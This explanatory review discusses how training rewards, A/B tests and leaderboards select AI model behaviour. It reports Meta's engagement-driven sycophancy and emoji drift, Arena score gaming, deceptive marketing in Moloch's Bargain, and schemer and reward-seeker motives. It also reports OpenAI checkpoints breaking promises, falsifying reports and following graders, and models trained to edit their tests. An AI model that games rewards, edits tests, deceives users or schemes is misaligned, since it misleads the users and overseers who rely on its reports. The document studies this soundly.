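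*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for Meta's social chat characters. The explicit goal was engagement, measured by how regularly people used the characters and how much they used them when they did. The main reward came from human annotators' preferences, and predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or click thumbs-up helped select fine-tuning examples. Eight versions were released to the public, and seven of them increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

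Version 12 was the exception. On conversations with real users, the reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. On internal conversations, this win rate was only 43.7%. User engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised the reward, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. It fell again after Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data, but emojis were still more than three times as common in version 15 as in version 1. Version 11 had one of the best engagement results of the series, with an 18.2% rise in the amount of use, so the developers would not have spotted the emoji problem from the A/B tests alone. They noticed it partly because they were already counting emojis. Over the whole series, the share of answers with a positive tone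 rose from about 45% to 60%. Meta made many changes between versions, including adding image generation, so the report cannot show how much of that rise came from selection for engagement.

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than user feedback. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users' opinions, which rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, after preference training had ended.

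These results don't contradict OpenAI's account. Few of the preference labels for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 came from people, so the study did not test a reward built from users' clicks. The results do make it plausible that supervised fine-tuning also contributed to the GPT-4o update's behavior, because each update involves new post-training and this one included fresher data.

### Public rankings

Developers also choose between versions using the public's votes on Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions there and published only the score of the one they released. In March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

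*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test of how much a developer could gain from chance alone. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to LMArena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The reported margins imply a standard error of about 11 points for each score, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. LMArena makes this point in its rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. But the noise also supports the researchers' argument, because a developer who can submit many copies and choose which one to publish benefits from it.

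The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulations put it at about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive after release. LMArena seems right about the simulation, and right that fresh votes remove the advantage due to luck.

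Fresh votes do not remove the advantage of a version that voters really prefer, and this advantage matters more for explaining a model's traits. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors. LMArena thinks it is good that the site helps developers find their best models. "Best" here means most popular with Arena's voters, who also reward headings, lists and compliance with unsafe requests. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that LMArena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking.

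Developers can also train on votes, because they receive data from their models' conversations. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge, so the result may not apply to the live ranking.

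Arena's organisers have tried to separate style from substance by adding differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model, so that each score reflects a model's strength with style held fixed. They first controlled for length, headings, bold text and lists, and the ranking changed. Their announcement, *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024), calls the effect of style "strong". By 2025 newer models looked more emotionally expressive, so Arena added controls for emojis and sentiment. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) cautions that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may also be better ones.

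These controls change the published score but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the votes still rewards the style. A developer who selects by the corrected score still favours any appealing trait the correction leaves out. Under the policy Arena (2026) published in April, developers may still test several versions before release and see the results privately, but a score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the release.

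### Is competition between developers a form of natural selection?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection applies to AI development. His argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations retain some of their traits, and some variants leave more copies than others. The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* explains that AI development probably meets all three. Models differ, developers copy or imitate the behaviour of earlier models, and the models that seem most useful get copied most.

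Hendrycks then argues that this process will favour selfish systems. He calls a system selfish if it furthers its own spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Companies that let AI systems work with fewer restrictions may outcompete more careful ones, so their systems will spread, and anyone who holds back will be at a competitive disadvantage.

One objection is that developers choose deliberately. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, and it has produced many docile animals because breeders wanted them. The three conditions imply that traits which help a model get copied will spread, but they don't determine which traits those are. People can also change the criteria. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B test results are good. Meta changed its guidelines when emoji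 use became excessive, and Arena changed how it calculates scores.

Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on how much freedom competition leaves developers to use better criteria. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) offers some support for his pessimism. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. But the simulations may exaggerate the reward for deception, because real customers can leave a seller when they find out it deceived them, and real companies face regulators and lawsuits.

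The real cases so far partly support each side. Despite its own testers' doubts, OpenAI launched a model that users liked, but it reversed the decision within days. Flattery and emojis are easy to see, though, and a company can remove them without necessarily losing many users. A harder test of the argument would be a trait that raises engagement and harms users without their noticing. The best evidence would come from developers' records of the versions they rejected, especially how often they rejected one because of how it behaved even though users preferred it.

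## What selective pressures reveal about a model's motives

An investigator may show that a reward favoured a behaviour without knowing the model's motive for it. Suppose developers train a coding model by running its programs against tests. The model might write working code to help the user, to pass the tests or to get a high score. If every test is correct and only the tests affect the score, all three motives earn the same reward, but they can lead to different behaviour later.

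| Situation | Aims to help the user | Aims to pass the tests | Aims for a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with correct tests that set the score | Writes working code | Writes working code | Writes working code |
| One test is wrong | Writes working code and reports the test | Satisfies the wrong test | Satisfies the wrong test if that scores higher |
| The model believes that the grader rewards only short code | Writes working code | Writes code that passes | Writes short code, even if it fails |

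A *motive* here is a pattern in a model's computation that favours whichever actions are predicted to bring about a particular result. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses the idea this way to predict what a model will do. The term doesn't imply that the model has feelings, and one model can have several motives.

Training does not separate motives that earn the same reward, so the initial mix of motives matters a lot. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates a model with three internal patterns. One usually fails at the training task. The other two succeed equally often in training, but one of them behaves badly elsewhere. Success in training followed the same curve in every run, regardless of which successful pattern was more common at first. The model behaved well outside training only in the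 run that began with more of the well-behaved pattern.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a similar effect into a real language model by labelling tasks with years. Training on tasks labelled 2025 improved the model's performance on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027. Another round of training, on the 2026 tasks, corrected its underperformance on those but not on the 2027 tasks. As in their other experiments, they had planted the pattern beforehand.

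### The argument from human evolution

The best-known argument that selection can produce unexpected motives comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet few people make that their goal. They want sex, children and good stories for their own sake, and many use contraception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and others infer from this that training an AI system to do one thing may produce one that pursues something else.

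One reply is that selection never targeted reproductive success. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, but the target is the trait itself. A breeder who lets mostly pale moths reproduce gives the genes for paleness a high fitness, but the breeder is selecting for paleness. In the wild, the favoured trait can change. Dark moths spread in England when soot blackened the cities, and pale moths recovered when the air cleared. On this view, the test is whether people still have the desires that selection favoured, and mostly they do. Most people still have children or want them, and foraging societies limited family size long before modern contraception. If the analogy holds at all, a model trained consistently towards one thing might keep pursuing it more reliably than people do.

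Defenders of the analogy answer that survival and reproduction explain why selection favoured dark wings at one time and pale wings at another. In breeding, the explanation is reversed, because the breeder's preference for pale moths determines which ones reproduce. They add that the argument never required people's desires to change, since the same desires can come to have different consequences, as when contraception lets people have sex without having children.

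The two sides can agree on that last point. For the coding model, this means a wish to pass tests could persist unchanged in a setting where the tests are wrong. The two sides disagree about a stronger claim, that a trained system will by default behave in ways its training would never have favoured. Human history is weak evidence for that claim, since most of what people do still serves desires their ancestors had.

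Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training because the two pass on learning differently. An animal passes on its genes but not what it learned during its life. Pope assumes that a human brain makes two updates a second for 20 years. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

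Pope thinks this bottleneck explains why human abilities grew so suddenly once culture got round it. Gradient training has no such bottleneck, because it keeps updating the same weights. To recreate the human case, developers would have to build a learner whose objective left out what they wanted, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process supervising it, and then leave it alone. Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light* (2026) draws a related distinction between evolution, which produces variants without regard to what will succeed, and gradient training, in which the gradient specifies how to change the learner.

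Pope's calculation mainly concerns how fast abilities grow and has less bearing on motives. Gradient training can produce the wrong goal without any such bottleneck. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Reinforcement learning on a language model also partly resembles evolution, because the model samples its attempts before anyone knows which will succeed, and the reward usually depends on the result rather than the reasoning behind it.

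As a counterexample, the human case still shows that selecting for something need not produce a mind that pursues it. But an investigator needs evidence from AI training to predict which motives it will produce.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning need not produce a model that wants reward, even though the algorithm increases reward. When an agent earns a reward for picking up rubbish, the update strengthens the computations that recognised the rubbish and moved towards it. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The update doesn't require the agent to have any concept of reward. Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal above all, and that people should not read a reward function as a statement of how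 good different outcomes are.

One objection is that a capable model can predict what will score highly. When the highest-scoring action isn't the one that does the task well, a policy that chooses actions by their expected reward will outscore one that tries to do the task, so training should gradually favour it. Turner answers that the agent may never try the action that reward-seeking would recommend. This is the limit of coverage, since training can't reinforce an action the agent never tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) supports this with a text game for which the researchers wrote all the pretraining data. Before training, it estimated how many groups of attempts would include a successful use of a new action. This estimate predicted how often a model would learn to switch to that action.

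Another objection is that Turner's claim holds only for certain algorithms. Some agents plan by predicting the reward each action would bring, and those agents do aim at reward in a fairly literal sense. Developers usually train language models with policy gradients, which need no such prediction. But a language model can reason in words about who will grade its answer, so the choice of algorithm does not settle whether the model aims at reward.

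Turner is right that reward need not become a model's goal, but the prediction that it won't is harder to defend now that models have reasoned explicitly about their graders. Højmark and colleagues give an example from a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, saved before any safety training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. This example doesn't show whether the model valued the reward for its own sake.

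### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris's framework covers both possibilities. It predicts that a pattern gains influence over a model's actions if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen that pattern. A pattern has influence to the extent that removing it would change what the model does. To compare possible motives, an investigator draws a causal diagram from the model's actions to the reward, and from the reward to the patterns that remain when the model is in use. The investigator then works out how much each motive would contribute to its own survival.

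Their main example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Three broad classes of motive could do as well as possible under this reward:

- *Fitness-seekers* pursue selection itself or something that leads directly to it. Reward-seekers, which aim for a high reward, are the main example.
- *Schemers* pursue something that selection would make possible, such as a long-term goal, and so want to be selected as a means to it.
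- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the reader in conversation, which together earn a high reward.

The motive the developers intended may score slightly lower than these. A model that wants only to write correct code loses points whenever a test is wrong or the reward model rates worse code higher. Developers can narrow the gap by improving the reward, or by changing the instructions to match the behaviour that gets rewarded, as in inoculation prompting.

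The motives a model ends up with depend on how well each one does under the reward and on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, meaning everything else that makes a motive more or less likely. For example, pretraining makes some motives familiar to the model. A single general motive might take fewer weights to represent than many narrow ones, while narrow habits might need less reasoning and so act faster. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which some people take as a reason to expect scheming.

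A calculation with invented numbers shows how priors and reward combine. Suppose a wish to help drives 90% of a model's attempts and a wish to score highly drives 10%. One test in 20 is wrong, so helpful attempts average a reward of 0.95 and score-seeking attempts average 1. If the two motives compete under the replicator equation, the odds of score-seeking grow by a factor of exp(0.05t) over training time t. At t = 10, helpfulness still drives about 85% of attempts, but by t = 100 it drives only about 6%. With no wrong tests, it would stay at 90% however long training lasted. An investigator therefore needs to know where the model started, how flawed the reward was and how long training lasted.

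Developers' own testing complicates this prediction by adding another round of selection. Early events in training also matter, because a model penalised a few times for a clumsy form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have earned more reward.

The main criticism is that the framework leaves out reflection. A capable system might think about its motives and revise them, and could end up with motives very different from any its rewards favoured. A commenter on the original post predicted that reflection would be among the main influences on the motives of powerful systems. In a later clarification, Mallen accepts the criticism and allows that reflection and deliberation might turn out to be the dominant cause. Mallen adds that much of human motivation comes from culture and not from natural selection on behaviour, and expects the same of AI systems once they can share memories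 and learn from one another. The framework is therefore most useful for present models, whose motives training shapes more directly.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

An investigator who knows that several motives could earn full reward still doesn't know which to expect. *Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy model to examine when training would favor reward-seeking. It divides a language model's attempts at each task into those where the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that, and those where it relies on *local skill*, meaning habits that work on that particular task.

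Let p be the share of attempts that involve reward-seeking, s the average reward of those attempts, and l the average reward of the others. The model's average reward on the task is then

p × s + (1 − p) × l

For a single task, the toy model's assumptions lead to equations of this form:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s − l)

ds/dt = a × p × s(1 − s)

dl/dt = b × (1 − p) × l(1 − l)

The first is the replicator equation for two types, in which reward-seeking spreads while it earns more reward than local skill does. In the other two equations, both kinds of attempt improve with practice, so the kind the model uses more often improves faster. The constants a and b, called *learnabilities*, set how quickly each skill improves. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect reward of 1.

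Suppose reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts and earns an average reward of 0.6, local skill initially earns 0.3, and a and b are both 1. Local skill gets almost all the practice, so its average reward catches up before reward-seeking reaches 1.3% of attempts. Local skill then earns more, and reward-seeking dies out. On a single task, reward-seeking can win only if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves quickly enough to gain one.

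Training on many tasks adds another factor, *transfer*, which is the extent to which a change on one task carries over to others. A habit of asking what the grader wants might help on almost any task, while a trick for one kind of puzzle might be useless outside it. If a model trains on 50 tasks like the one above, and reward-seeking transfers fully but local skill doesn't transfer at all, the log odds of reward-seeking at first rise 50 times as fast as they do with one task. Reward-seeking accounts for more than half of the attempts while local skill still earns less than 0.4, and after that local skill gets too little practice to catch up.

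The post defines *critical diversity* as the smallest number of tasks at which reward-seeking wins. Critical diversity is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Simulations in which tasks varied in difficulty and in similarity to one another showed the same pattern.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The analysis treats every attempt as one kind or the other and adds up the effects from different tasks. It also assumes that getting better at a task by habit does nothing for reward-seeking attempts, although in practice a model that reasons about its grader still needs to know how to program. The post notes that including this effect would make reward-seeking win more easily. Other assumptions favor reward-seeking, because the analysis includes no penalty for the extra reasoning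 and assumes that local skill transfers less well. If local skill transferred as well as reward-seeking does, task variety would give reward-seeking much less of an advantage. *Physics of RL* proposes measuring these quantities in small language models before relying on the prediction, which remains a hypothesis about real training.

### Measuring reward-seeking in OpenAI's models

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, devised an experiment that separates motives by changing what a model believes. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader (any process that scores its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. If a model is seeking reward, changing its belief about the grader should change its behaviour.

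A model can act on a belief without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning is not enough. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because models sometimes treat this as a test. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that described the grader's preferences as fact. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the fine-tuned models could not copy the behaviour from them.

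Early versions of the experiment changed only the belief about the grader, and the results were ambiguous. A model that learns that graders like a certain coding style may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers solved this by setting the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is

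rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when users prefer it

If the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap in users' favour would be negative. The researchers chose harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. They also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with an invented European law. For most comparisons they used the difference in log odds, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

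To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that small differences in the results are hard to interpret.

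Across four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly sided with the grader, on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. Its choices between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little, so the trend does not look like a general increase in how readily the model acts on new beliefs. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

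Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, then faced a task that required the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
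|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. The large gap therefore came mostly from the model becoming honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. This is still evidence of reward-seeking, because the model kept breaking its promise in the other condition, where leaders wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

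Training a model to cheat also widened the gap. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where they learned to edit the tests. On one style choice, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Cheating does not by itself imply reward-seeking. A model could learn to skip difficult tests by rote without considering the grader, as the same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains. But the documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the wider gaps suggest that their training had taught them something more general than those tricks.

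The o3 trend comes from one training run, and the checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the released o3. Most of the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, and the researchers adjusted their procedure extensively before it worked reliably. If another model showed no gap, it might have failed to recall the documents.

A large gap also doesn't distinguish a model that values high scores for their own sake from a schemer that wants them as a means to something else, because both would follow the grader in this experiment. To tell them apart, researchers would need a situation in which satisfying the grader no longer served the schemer's other goal.
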